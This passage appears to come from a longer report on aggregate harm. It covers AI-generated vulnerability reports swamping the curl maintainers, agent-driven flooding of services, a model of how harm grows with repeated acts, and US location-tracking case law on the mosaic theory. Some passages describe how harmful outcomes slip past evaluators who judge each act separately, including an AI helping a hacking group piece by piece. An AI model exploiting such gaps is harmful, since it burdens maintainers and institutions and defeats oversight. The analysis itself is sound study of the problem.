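# How AI agents should weigh actions that are harmless singly but harmful when repeated at scale

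## How harmless acts add up to harm

Aggregate harm is harm done by a set of acts, none of which does noticeable harm alone. One car's exhaust does almost no harm, but the exhaust from a whole city's traffic makes people ill. Law and moral philosophy have both struggled with this kind of harm because they usually judge each act separately, by what it did. US courts faced the problem when police became able to follow a person's movements for weeks. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can send messages, browse the web and run code for someone, raise it again on a larger scale. An agent can take ten thousand steps that each pass a check for harm and still do considerable damage overall.

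### Bug reports to the curl project

Volunteer software maintainers have already run into this problem. curl is a free tool and code library for moving data across the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Of the seven people on its security team in 2025, only its founder, Daniel Stenberg, worked on it full time. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, paying cash to anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 flaws, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). By then the bounty was also attracting "slop", reports that a language model had made up and nobody had checked. About a fifth of that year's submissions were slop, and only about 5% of all submissions described a real vulnerability.

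Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Some of these people had perhaps three hours a week for curl altogether. One bad report a month would have been only an irritation, but eight reports had come in during the week before Stenberg wrote.

The curl project tried milder remedies first, but they failed. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, a form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to it. Bans did little, since a banned user could open a new account the next day. So the project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. Stenberg had reasoned the year before that without the money, fewer people would run random AI queries in the hope of income, and in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) described the decision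 as "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

The invented reports stopped coming, but the load got worse. By April 2026, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Nearly all involved AI, and 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, as high a share as before the AI wave. On one day in May the team received 18 reports, as many as used to come in two months (*Daniel's week* newsletter, May 18, 2026). In October, about ten a day arrived for several days (*Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026). In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg calls this mix of high volume and high quality a much harder challenge than the junk.

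A good report takes longer to deal with than a bad one. On November 5, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that scans open-source code for flaws and that curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned of. So 41 of the 45 findings identified real problems. Eleven of those were still waiting for a fix two weeks later, and another 25 findings arrived in early December, which the team put off until after its next release (*Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026).

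The curl team also can't ignore reports of trivial flaws. If it declines to give a genuine flaw an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (a "CVE"), someone else can issue one through the catalogue's appeals process, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). The team therefore has to look at every accurate report, however unlikely the flaw is to hurt anyone.

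Most of this evidence is one maintainer's account of one project, and he was under strain. But more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Maintainers quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) describe similar pressure, and one project had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. A rough experiment also supports his account. curl refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, and *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes relief within days and a return to work that the reports had crowded out. The pause harmed no paying customers, but in August it was not yet known whether attackers had benefited.

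The load also brings benefits. Bugs get fixed, and the same easily available AI help has brought curl more new contributors than in any earlier year, some of whom send in fixes for the reported bugs (*Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026).

### What agents change

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines AI agents as systems based on language models with some autonomy and access to tools. This includes ordinary chatbots, since most can now search the web. More capable agents make phone calls, write and run scripts, and carry out long tasks without anyone watching each step.

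Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that people could always file hundreds of public comments, applications or complaints, but doing so took time, money or labor, and many institutions relied on this as an unwritten limit. A claim with a one-in-ten chance of winning €50 is worth €5 on average, so hardly anyone will spend an evening writing a letter to pursue it. Once an agent can write the letter in a minute, it makes sense for everyone with such a claim to send one, even though no law has changed and no claimant has done anything improper.

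AI lowers the cost of producing vulnerability reports but not the cost of reviewing them. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 of engineers' time. Each finding therefore cost about nine cents to produce and would cost about $36 to review. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes et al. (2026) call the result a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by drawing on a shared resource, here reviewers' attention, and all of them together exhaust it.

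Agents are also fast. One operator can run many at once, and a single task may start several more (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, *Who Owns This Agent?*, 2026). *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that agents' actions are often more correlated than the human actions they replace, because the underlying models had similar training. A thousand people using the same model to hunt for bugs will find many of the same ones, whereas people searching by hand would look in different places. The curl team, for example, now has to sort through detailed duplicate reports.

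It is uncertain how far this has gone. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand for government services that an official or another reputable source blamed on AI. Some German social courts, for instance, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-written claims. The method cannot show that AI caused any of the surges. In almost every case, a person still handled everything except the writing. This could be reassuring, or it could mean that automating the writing was enough to cause surges and that more will follow when agents take over the rest.

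### Repetition, combination and population effects

Harmless acts add up to harm in three ways. The first is repetition, in which one agent or account does the same kind of act many times. Ringing a neighbor's doorbell two hundred times in a week is harassment, even though ringing it once to ask about a parcel is no trouble. Similarly, courts call someone a vexatious litigant for repeatedly filing meritless claims, each of which the law allows.

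Different harmless pieces, usually of information, become harmful when someone combines them. One person mentions that the family at number 12 leaves on Friday, another that their alarm is broken, and a third that they keep a key under the flowerpot. Each remark is small talk, but a burglar who hears all three knows when the house will be empty and how to get in without setting off an alarm. Großmann gives an example involving an AI system. A small hacking group encounters unfamiliar software, and the system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts some existing code. Each answer is permissible, but together they may make the hack feasible.

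In a population effect, many agents serving different people each act once or a few times, and their actions together cause harm. Each person who cuts across the corner of a lawn walks on it for two seconds, but by spring there is a bare path. If the courts are right about the cause, the German claims are another example, since most claimants presumably filed one each.

The curl reports involve both repetition and a population effect. One scanner sending 45 findings is repetition, while the hundreds of reports that arrived over a few months came from many people who had each found something. A remedy for one can fail to address the other. In October curl cut the number of proposed code changes that any contributor may have open at once to two, which stops a single eager person with an agent but not five hundred people with two proposals each. Click farms exploit this gap by using many accounts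 to make repeated actions look like genuine popularity.

### The harm function

H(n) is the total harm that n acts of one kind do. One unit is the smallest harm that anyone would notice, so any harm below 1 passes as harmless. The table shows four shapes H can take, using invented numbers.

| Shape | Formula | H(1) | H(10) | H(100) | H(1,000) | H(10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.01 per act | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
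| Threshold | 0 for the first 2,000 acts, then 0.1 per act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Accelerating | 0.0001 per pair of acts | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Levelling off | 20 × (1 − e^(−n/100)) | 0.2 | 1.9 | 12.6 | 20 | 20 |

Harm is proportional to the number of acts when each act adds a small amount regardless of the others. Reviewing time grows roughly this way, at half an hour per finding. The expected number of failures does too. A system that fails once in a million uses poses a negligible risk to one user, but over a billion uses it can be expected to fail a thousand times.

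Anything with a fixed capacity, from a volunteer team to a shared online service, has a threshold. If maintainers can clear ten reports a week, nine a week create no backlog, but twelve leave two unread each week and 104 after a year. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes working beyond that threshold, where the backlog grows unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive.

When harm comes from combining pieces of information, it typically grows faster than the number of pieces. A phone's location records are the standard example. Ten facts about a person make 45 pairs, and a hundred facts make 4,950, so if the damage comes from what two facts reveal together, ten times as many facts do about a hundred times the damage. Real information won't follow this pattern exactly, because many pairs reveal nothing and some groups of three reveal a great deal.

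Harm levels off when early acts have already done most of the possible damage. Once half the office has heard a secret, further retellings hardly matter. Similarly, once an open project has stopped accepting newcomers, another thousand bad submissions may add little harm, because the openness is already gone. In a single case, harm can barely grow at first, then rise steeply, then level off.

The levelling-off case has the highest H(1), 0.2, but the lowest H(10,000), while the threshold and accelerating cases start at exactly zero and end with the most harm. An evaluator (anyone who tests or monitors an AI system for harm) therefore cannot infer anything about H(10,000) from an H(1) close to zero. Multiplying H(1) by 10,000 gives the right answer in the proportional case, but it predicts no harm in the threshold and accelerating cases and overstates the harm in the levelling-off case a hundredfold.

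The evaluator would do better to ask what the latest act adds to those before it, H(n) − H(n−1), but this test also fails here. In the accelerating row, the ten-thousandth act adds 0.9999, the most that any act in the table adds and just short of noticeable. An agent that refused only acts with a noticeable effect of their own would therefore refuse none of these.

### Which acts, over what period, and who counts

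Using H(n) requires deciding which acts to count together. Forty-five findings in one email clearly belong together, but it is less clear whether they belong with reports from strangers who happened to run a similar model on the same code. Accurate and invented reports belong in the same count when measuring the maintainers' hours, but probably not when assigning blame. Counting by account is simple, but as curl's bans showed, people can easily open new accounts.

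When harm comes from exceeding a team's capacity, the rate of actions matters more than the total. Two thousand reports over twenty years is about two a week, which was curl's average in the first half of 2025, but two thousand in a month would overwhelm the team. The count can reasonably restart once the backlog clears. If the harm comes from combining information, the count should perhaps never restart, because someone who keeps a fact can combine it with another one years later. curl's limit of two open proposals needs no fixed period, because a contributor may send a third as soon as the maintainers have dealt with one of the first two.

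Each party has only some of the information needed to track repeated acts. A person who sends one report sees only that report. The curl team sees all the reports but often not who or what is behind them, and even counting them has become harder since most moved to a public tracker in October. The company that hosts the model can see which account made which calls, but Chocron and colleagues point out that it cannot see what the agent then did in the world. Public records of AI harm do not supply the missing information. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, with more than 1,200 entries, cannot easily capture harms that do not occur as separate events. The database relies on journalists, who may never find a single incident to report among ten thousand acceptable acts.

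## How courts came to judge location tracking as a whole

When police track someone's location, they keep all the records in one file. Each record of where a car or phone was may be trivial, but having them together made aggregate harm easier for US courts to see than it is for a curl maintainer or a company that hosts a model. The courts still took nearly thirty years to address it.

### What the Fourth Amendment regulates

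The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures". It doesn't apply to police actions that are neither searches nor seizures, so it leaves the police free to take those actions against anyone without asking a judge. A search has to be reasonable, which usually means getting a warrant first. To get one, the police must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime and specify what they want to search. A defendant can ask the court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search.

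For a long time the courts mostly asked whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), government agents had listened in on a public phone booth, and the Supreme Court asked instead whether they had invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. To meet that standard, the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

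Judges applied these tests to one police act at a time. The law professor Orin Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls this the sequential approach. If an officer notices an expensive stereo in an apartment, moves it to find the serial number and writes the number down, the court considers the moving and the writing separately. Under this approach, if no step is a search, the investigation as a whole isn't one either, however long it lasts. The mosaic theory holds instead that a series of police steps can be a search when judged as a whole, even if no single step is one.

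### One journey with a beeper

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983) concerned a single drive. Minnesota officers suspected a man of buying chloroform to make drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a five-gallon container before he bought it. They followed the container by car toward Wisconsin until the driver began driving evasively, then gave up the chase and lost the signal. About an hour later, a monitor in a helicopter picked up the signal again, now stationary, at a cabin that Knotts occupied. The officers watched the cabin on and off for three days, got a warrant, and found a drug laboratory.

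All nine justices sided with the government, though four did not join Justice Rehnquist's opinion. Rehnquist reasoned that a driver on public roads "voluntarily conveyed to anyone who wanted to look" his route, stops and destination. Police could have seen the same things by following him by car the whole way. The officers had failed to do this, but Rehnquist considered it enough that someone could have.

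Knotts objected that such a rule would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. Rehnquist answered that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever came about, the Court could decide then whether different principles applied. The police had used the beeper far more narrowly, to follow one drum on one trip, and nothing in the record showed that they kept listening after the drum arrived.

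### Twenty-eight days of GPS

The practice that Rehnquist had put off considering reached the courts in a drug case. In 2004, a task force of the FBI and Washington police began investigating Antoine Jones, who owned a nightclub in the city, and Lawrence Maynard, who managed it. The police obtained a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep that Jones drove, but they installed it a day late and in Maryland, where the warrant did not apply, so the courts treated the tracking as warrantless. The tracker ran 24 hours a day for 28 days and produced 2,000 pages of data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* (2012). Prosecutors used the data to link Jones to a house where police had found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

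In August 2010 three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, unanimously reversed Jones's conviction. In *USA v. Lawrence Maynard*, Judge Douglas Ginsburg (2010) read Knotts as a ruling about a person's movements from one place to another, not that people have no privacy in their movements "whatsoever, world without end". He then asked whether Jones had exposed a month of movements to the public, and divided the question into two parts.

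The government argued that Jones had exposed his movements to the public, because officers could lawfully have followed him everywhere for a month. Judge Ginsburg thought the test was what a reasonable person expects others actually to do, not what they could lawfully do. He relied on cases such as *Bond v. United States* (2000), where a border agent squeezed a bus passenger's soft luggage and felt a brick of drugs. Passengers expect other people to move their bags, but not to feel them for their contents, so the squeeze was a search. Similarly, a stranger might follow someone home from the market once, but the chance that the stranger would do it again every day for a month is "essentially nil".

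Ginsburg also argued that a month of trips could be private even if each trip was public, citing a 1989 case about criminal records. The Supreme Court had let the FBI withhold "rap sheets" because people had a separate privacy interest in the compilation, even though every event listed was already a matter of public record. A month of movements also reveals things that no single trip does, such as what a person does repeatedly and what he never does. A trip to a gynecologist's office reveals little about a woman by itself, but it reveals more if she goes to a baby supply store a few weeks later. The prosecutor had built his opening statement around the pattern in Jones's movements and told the jury to watch for it.

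Ginsburg compared this reasoning to the "mosaic theory" that the government often used in national security cases. Officials use that theory to withhold a harmless-looking document because a hostile reader could piece it together with others. For example, someone who has an order for snow boots, an advertisement for Norwegian interpreters and a list of canceled leave may guess where the troops are going. Ginsburg quoted the Supreme Court's version from *CIA v. Sims* (1985): "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broader view. Kerr gave the Fourth Amendment argument the same name on the day of the decision, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Introduces "Mosaic Theory" Of Fourth Amendment*. The government had long argued that harmless facts add up when it wanted to withhold them, but it argued against Jones that four weeks of public movements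 deserved no more protection than one drive.

The government asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010), and the court refused. Chief Judge David Sentelle dissented, writing that a driver's expectation of privacy in any one trip is zero and that "[t]he sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." The arithmetic is correct, but Sentelle assumed that the whole is worth only the sum of what its parts are worth alone, which is false when harm comes from pairs of facts.

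In his better argument, Sentelle was willing to grant that a month of trips might reveal more than the separate trips, but he did not see why that should affect how much privacy Jones could expect. Jones drove on public roads every time, and each trip was just as public even if nobody watched all of them. To answer this, Ginsburg had to explain why people are entitled to rely on nobody combining their trips into one record.

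### Five justices in two opinions

The Supreme Court decided the case in January 2012 as *United States v. Jones*. All nine justices agreed that the police had searched Jones, but they disagreed about which act was the search. Justice Scalia, writing for five of them, held that the police carried out the search by attaching the tracker to the car and using it to get information. A car is one of the "effects" the amendment names, and the police had trespassed on it. Judge Kavanaugh, then on the D.C. Circuit, had suggested considering this narrower argument when he dissented alongside Sentelle.

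Under Scalia's reasoning, the length of the tracking doesn't matter, so two days of it would have been a search just as 28 days were. But his reasoning doesn't cover cases where the police can get a location without touching anything, as they can with a phone. The majority left such cases to the Katz test. Welty notes in *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking* that the majority kept this test alongside the trespass test.

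The other four justices would have used the Katz test from the start. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Breyer, Kagan and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, called the trespass reasoning "highly artificial". In his view, people accept that the police may follow someone on public streets for a short time, but not for a long time in most investigations. He did not say where the line was, only that four weeks was past it, and he left room for an exception for "extraordinary offenses", as quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap*. Before computers, he reasoned, the police had the resources to track only people of exceptional interest for weeks, so an ordinary person would not have expected it. The Congressional Research Service points out that this may not be the mosaic theory, since Alito's argument can rest on how surprising the tracking is, regardless of what the month of data showed.

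Justice Sotomayor's vote gave Scalia's opinion a majority, but she also agreed with Alito that long-term tracking invades privacy. GPS tracking yields a "wealth of detail" about a person's "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations", and people who know that the government may be compiling such a record may avoid saying certain things or meeting certain people. She also worried that tracking had become so cheap that practical obstacles no longer held the police back. She wanted judges to ask whether people reasonably expect anyone to record their movements and put them together.

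Alito and Sotomayor agree about *Jones* but differ over shorter periods. Alito's reason gets stronger the longer the tracking lasts, whereas Sotomayor's can apply on the first day, if that is when someone visits a clinic or a political meeting. She wrote that "even short-term monitoring" could reveal such things, and the U.S. Supreme Court took up her words in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) when it declined to make protection of phone location data depend on quantity. In 2012, however, neither opinion was binding. Five justices had accepted that long tracking invades privacy, but the Court decided *Jones* on other grounds.

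### Phone records and a whole city from the air

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) raised the privacy question again, this time without a trespass. Whenever a phone connects to an antenna, the carrier logs the time and the antenna, which shows roughly where the phone is. The FBI was investigating robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Michigan and Ohio. Prosecutors obtained these records for Timothy Carpenter's phone with court orders that required only reasonable grounds to think the records were relevant, a much lower standard than probable cause. They received 12,898 location points covering 127 days, about 101 a day, which placed the phone near four of the robberies. A court sentenced Carpenter to more than 100 years in prison.

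The Supreme Court ruled five to four that getting the records was a search. Chief Justice Roberts read two opinions in Jones as having already settled that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements. He considered the phone records more invasive than a tracker on a car because people leave their cars but carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. Carriers also keep the records for up to five years, so the police can trace where someone went in the past. Justice Alito, who had written one of the two Jones opinions Roberts relied on, dissented.

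Roberts called the decision narrow. *Carpenter v. United States*, Lexipol's guide for police, summarizes the rule this way: getting seven days or more of these records is a search, and the Court left shorter periods open. The number seven matches the smaller of the two court orders, which sought seven days of records from the carrier Sprint and produced two days' worth, but nothing in the Court's reasoning about 127 days leads to it.

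Baltimore tested the idea on a much larger scale. In a six-month pilot program, planes with high-resolution cameras photographed about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, according to Lauren Yu of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief against the program. The police used the images to trace people and vehicles from the scenes of serious crimes, though the photographs were too coarse to show a face. *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021) reports that in 2020 a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, upheld the program because it tracked only "pixelated dots" for short periods.

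The full court reversed that decision by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). The majority held that accessing the data was a search because it let police draw conclusions "from the whole of individuals' movements". The two sides disagreed partly about what was under review. A dot crossing a few blocks is anonymous, but anyone with a list of addresses can identify a dot that leaves the same house every morning. Researchers have measured how few recorded places it takes to single a person out. Unlike the earlier cases, this one had no suspect. The plaintiffs were community advocates challenging the collection of data on nearly everyone in the city.

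### The pattern argument

These opinions mix three arguments: that the whole record reveals patterns, that no private observer would have collected it, and that technology removed a cost that used to restrain the police. The arguments support different rules, so they are worth testing separately.

Some invented numbers can make the pattern argument precise. Suppose one adult in twenty is a heavy drinker who spends half of all evenings in a bar, while everyone else goes one evening in ten. If the police check where a man's car is on one evening and find it outside a bar, the chance that he is a heavy drinker rises from 5% to 21%. If they find it there on three evenings out of three, the chance is 87%, and after five out of five it is over 99%. Each sighting multiplies the odds by five, assuming that one evening doesn't affect the next. A month of trips can therefore come close to proving a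 habit for which a single trip is only weak evidence.

Judge Jay Richardson of the Fourth Circuit later used the same reasoning to deny protection to a short record, in a 2024 ruling that the Supreme Court has since set aside. Two hours of data might show a man visiting an apartment, a doctor's office and a gym, he wrote in a passage that Kerr quotes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Accessing Google Location History Records Is Not a Search*, but the man might be having an affair at the apartment or buying a couch. This reasoning is right about habits, but people may also want to keep a single visit private. An observer can learn a good deal from one hour at an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, and a man who was only buying a couch could still be suspected of an affair if his wife saw the record.

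So the pattern argument depends on what someone can infer from the records, and the number of days is only a rough measure of that. It takes several sightings to establish a habit, and more days usually reveal more. But two visits can be enough to suggest a pregnancy, and a phone left on a bedside table all weekend can generate hundreds of records that reveal almost nothing.

### The argument from what strangers would see

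The claim that no private observer would have seen all of a person's movements is a claim about probability. Suppose a particular stranger has a one in ten chance of seeing any given trip, and the trips are independent. The chance that this stranger sees both of two trips is one in a hundred, and the chance of seeing all of six is one in a million. The argument depends entirely on the number of trips, since each further trip makes it less likely that the stranger saw them all. It also proves more than Ginsburg needed. If the test is whether a stranger would have seen everything, a few days of tracking already fail it, and the other three weeks make no practical difference.

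A more serious weakness is that the argument makes privacy depend on what other people happen to do. A doorman may see a tenant come and go every day for a month. By this reasoning, the police could then record those comings and goings too, though the tenant would probably mind a police file much more than the doorman's memory. Alito acknowledged in Jones that phones and video cameras shape what people expect, so protection based on expectations could shrink as private tracking spreads.

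In Carpenter, a private company had already compiled the location records, so Roberts could not argue that nobody would. Older cases about bank records and dialed numbers had also held that people lose their expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily give a business. He therefore argued that phone users don't share their location in the ordinary sense, because they can hardly live without a phone and it creates the records without their doing anything beyond switching it on. That may be a good reason to protect the records, but it doesn't depend on how unlikely anyone is to compile them.

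### The cost argument

Following someone around the clock for 28 days with two officers at a time takes 1,344 hours of work, which costs $67,200 at $50 an hour. A police department will spend this on only a few suspects, whatever the law allows. An agent who had investigated Jones testified that physical surveillance "is actually hard" and that officers risk being spotted, so the team used GPS. Ginsburg noted that once the tracker is on the car, another day or week of tracking costs effectively nothing.

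Rehnquist answered this in Knotts: "We have never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality". Making a permissible practice cheaper does not make it wrong. But when the courts allowed the police to follow people on public roads, expense already limited how often they did it. Without that limit, the same permission covers far more surveillance than anyone had in mind. This is close to Großmann's point about the effort that filing a complaint used to take.

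The cost argument also answers an objection that the pattern argument can't. Sentelle saw no difference between a month of GPS tracking and a month of detectives watching the same man. The two may reveal the same things, and Ginsburg avoided that question by declining to rule on visual surveillance. But they obviously differ in cost, because detectives who spend a month on Jones can't spend it on anyone else.

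This argument depends on how many people the police can afford to look up, while the other two depend on how much they collect about one person. Suppose a department could look up, for free, where any resident was last Tuesday evening, and did so for a hundred thousand people. No single lookup would reveal a habit, and a neighbor could have seen any one of those residents that evening. The harm comes from repeating the lookup across so many people, but a court that counted days of tracking per person would find only one evening each. A judge can instead estimate from the method how many people the police could afford to look up, even before anyone has used it. Roberts touched on this in Carpenter when he observed that phone records cover everyone with a phone, so the police no longer have to decide in advance whom to follow.

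## The objection that no one can say how much is too much

A judge who accepts that a month of someone's movements deserves protection must still decide when the protection begins, and a police officer needs to know that before switching on a tracker. A rule is administrable if the people who must follow it can apply it in advance and different judges would apply it the same way. Kerr has argued since 2012 that the mosaic theory fails on both counts. His objection applies to any attempt to judge small acts together, because someone always has to decide which acts to count, over what period, and what total is too much.

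### What a judge would have to decide

Kerr listed questions that a court would have to answer if it adopted the mosaic theory, beginning with which standard to use. Judge Ginsburg had asked what a stranger might see, Alito what people expect of the police, and Sotomayor how easily the government could learn about someone's private life. Alito's standard would depend on public expectations, but few people have taken part in an investigation, and many get their idea of police work from television. A hit series could therefore reduce everyone's protection by showing detectives with advanced gadgets, or increase it by showing lazy ones. The court would also have to decide when the police have made a mosaic, since they might collect thousands of records without combining them in one database, or build the database without analyzing it.

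Then the court has to decide which acts to count together. The investigators in Jones's case used phone location records, a camera and visual surveillance as well as the GPS tracker. Suppose seven days of GPS tracking counts as a search, and the police use GPS for six days, phone records for three and visual surveillance for one. The total is ten days if the judge adds up the methods, but only six, below the threshold, if the judge counts GPS alone. Email logs and card statements can reveal details of someone's life without giving any locations, so the court would also have to decide whether to count those.

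The duration of surveillance is no easier to measure. An officer can set a GPS device to record for one hour a day, and after four weeks a court could call the result 28 days of monitoring or 28 hours. If the device records only at midnight on the first of each month, a month of tracking yields one observation. Kerr also asks whether a mosaic has a half-life, so that earlier surveillance eventually stops counting. With a seven-day limit, the police might track a man for five days, give up, then reopen the case years later and track him for three more. The total is eight days, though neither period reaches seven.

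Even if the court finds that a search occurred, it still has to decide what would make the search reasonable. A warrant must "particularly" describe the place to be searched, but a mosaic search happens wherever the suspect goes, and it counts as a search because it is so broad. The court would also have to decide what the police need probable cause to believe. In 2011 a federal magistrate judge in Maryland refused a warrant to locate a fugitive because the fugitive's whereabouts were not evidence of a crime.

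The last question is what remedy a court should order. If the police track someone for ten days under a seven-day limit, a court could exclude all ten days of evidence or only the last three. If they learned of the crime on day two, their tracking was not yet a search, but that day became part of one when they passed the limit. Kerr also uses a Michigan heroin case in which three defendants shared three cars. Investigators had tracked one car for two months, another for a few days and the third for two days. A court would have to work out which defendants could object to which tracking.

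One of these questions, whether 28 one-hour recordings count as 28 days or 28 hours, only needs someone to pick a rule, as a hotel does when it sets a checkout time. Deciding whether to admit the evidence from day two is harder, because excluding it penalizes officers for something that was lawful when they did it, while admitting it lets the police keep part of what the court has called an illegal search.

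### Always or never

Kerr thinks judges should treat a police method as always a search or never one. His model is *Katz*, where the Court did not let the police listen for a few minutes before protection began. He agrees that courts should sometimes extend protection when technology gives the police new powers, and relax it when technology helps criminals, which he calls "equilibrium-adjustment". The mosaic theory has the same aim, but he considers it an awkward halfway measure because it makes the same method sometimes a search and sometimes not.

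He also worried that police equipment changes so fast that courts may settle questions about it only after it has gone out of use. His other worry was that partial protection from judges might discourage legislators from acting, although they are better placed to hold hearings, choose an arbitrary number and change it later. Congress, for example, passed a financial privacy law in 1978, two years after the Supreme Court declined to protect bank records. He acknowledged that he had little evidence that the mosaic theory would prevent such laws. His evidence was mainly that location privacy bills seemed to have stalled in the months after *Jones*.

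### Gaming the line, and what the police already know

In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, an outside expert's filing in *Chatrie v. United States*, Kerr (2026) told the Supreme Court that fifteen years of experience had shown the theory to be "impossible to administer coherently". He argued that any line invites evasion. If a week of records is a search, an officer can take six days and 23 hours of records and then do the same again. An officer who did this every week would stay under the limit and still get 167 of every 168 hours, over 99% of a person's movements.

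A better-designed limit would stop this trick. For example, the police could be allowed no more than 24 hours of records from any 30-day period, however they divide their requests. An officer who always took the maximum would then get records of about 3% of the person's time. But to prevent gaming, a workable limit needs several numbers, and nothing in the Fourth Amendment indicates what they should be.

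Kerr also argued, quoting his own 2025 book, that "the invasiveness of new facts always depends on what else we know." A record that a man took a train to Albany on Friday reveals little, unless the police already know that someone killed his business partner there that night. To apply a rule based on the actual intrusion, a judge would have to list everything the police knew beforehand. This argument is harder to answer than the complaint about vague lines, because even a perfectly clear limit on hours would often fail to track the intrusion.

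### Replies to Kerr

At first, the theory's supporters mainly replied that they trusted the courts to answer these questions. According to Kerr, one group wrote that solving such puzzles "is why we have judges". He answered that if the questions have answers, the theory's supporters should supply them.

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, drafted a model statute that sets different requirements for surveillance of different lengths, with cutoffs such as twenty minutes and 48 hours. Kerr objects that this is a proposal for legislators and leaves the constitutional question open. But it does answer the charge that nobody can say how much is too much. The cutoffs are arbitrary, but so is a highway speed limit of 65, which drivers and judges apply easily. A limit on total surveillance is harder to apply, though, because it depends on earlier surveillance and perhaps on what other officers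 did, while a speed limit depends only on how fast one car is going at one moment.

The law professors David Gray and Danielle Citron proposed that courts ask what a technology makes possible, instead of how much the police used it in a particular case. If a tool allows continuous and indiscriminate surveillance, the Fourth Amendment would regulate even a brief use of it. This test is easy to apply once a court has classified the tool, but it treats an officer who uses the tool for a minute like one who uses it for a year. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin and his colleagues instead tried to compute a limit from location data.

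Matthew Tokson's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020) offered a compromise by separating a strong theory from a weak one. Under the strong theory, a court considers everything the government knows about a person. If officials already know that John sees a podiatrist and eats pretzels, looking at his utility bills might complete the mosaic and so be a search. Under the weak theory, a court considers only how much information the police seek with one method, and weighs that amount alongside the cost of the surveillance and how intimate the place or thing is. Tokson would reject the strong theory, largely for Kerr's reasons, and keep the weak one. Courts applying the weak theory don't have to list what the police already know, but they also don't take that knowledge into account.

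Tokson also counted 139 opinions that had applied *Carpenter* to reach a new conclusion about what is a search, and 71 of them took the amount of data into account. None of the other 68 rejected doing so, and most of those were cursory or rested on other grounds. Only seven of more than 600 decisions citing *Carpenter* used the phrase "mosaic theory" or something like it. After adding the few that expressly accepted or rejected the theory, he counted about 73 decisions in favor of some version of it and 3 against.

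These preliminary counts show that judges are willing to consider amount, but not that they do so consistently. In Tokson's examples, one court found that getting a single internet address was not a search, while another gave weight to more than a month of GPS tracking. Almost any standard would separate those two cases. A better test of consistency would be to give several judges the same borderline facts and see whether they agreed. Kerr thinks they would not, and says that courts look back over the record and decide whether something "search-like" happened.

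Kerr's alternative also requires someone to decide how much is too much. Tokson's review of his 2025 book, *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, points out that equilibrium-adjustment applies only when a technology is transformative enough, and that Kerr calls this judgment intuitive. Kerr thinks the phone records in *Carpenter* were too imprecise to justify new protection, but according to the review he doesn't say how precise they would have to be. The advantage of his approach is that a court sets the threshold once for each technology, so officers don't have to work it out in every investigation.

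### Two hours near a credit union

The U.S. Supreme Court faced the question in a case about very little data. On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had approached from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone. The police learned nothing more and had no suspect to track, so they used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones that were inside a certain area at a certain time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, and it received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Court.

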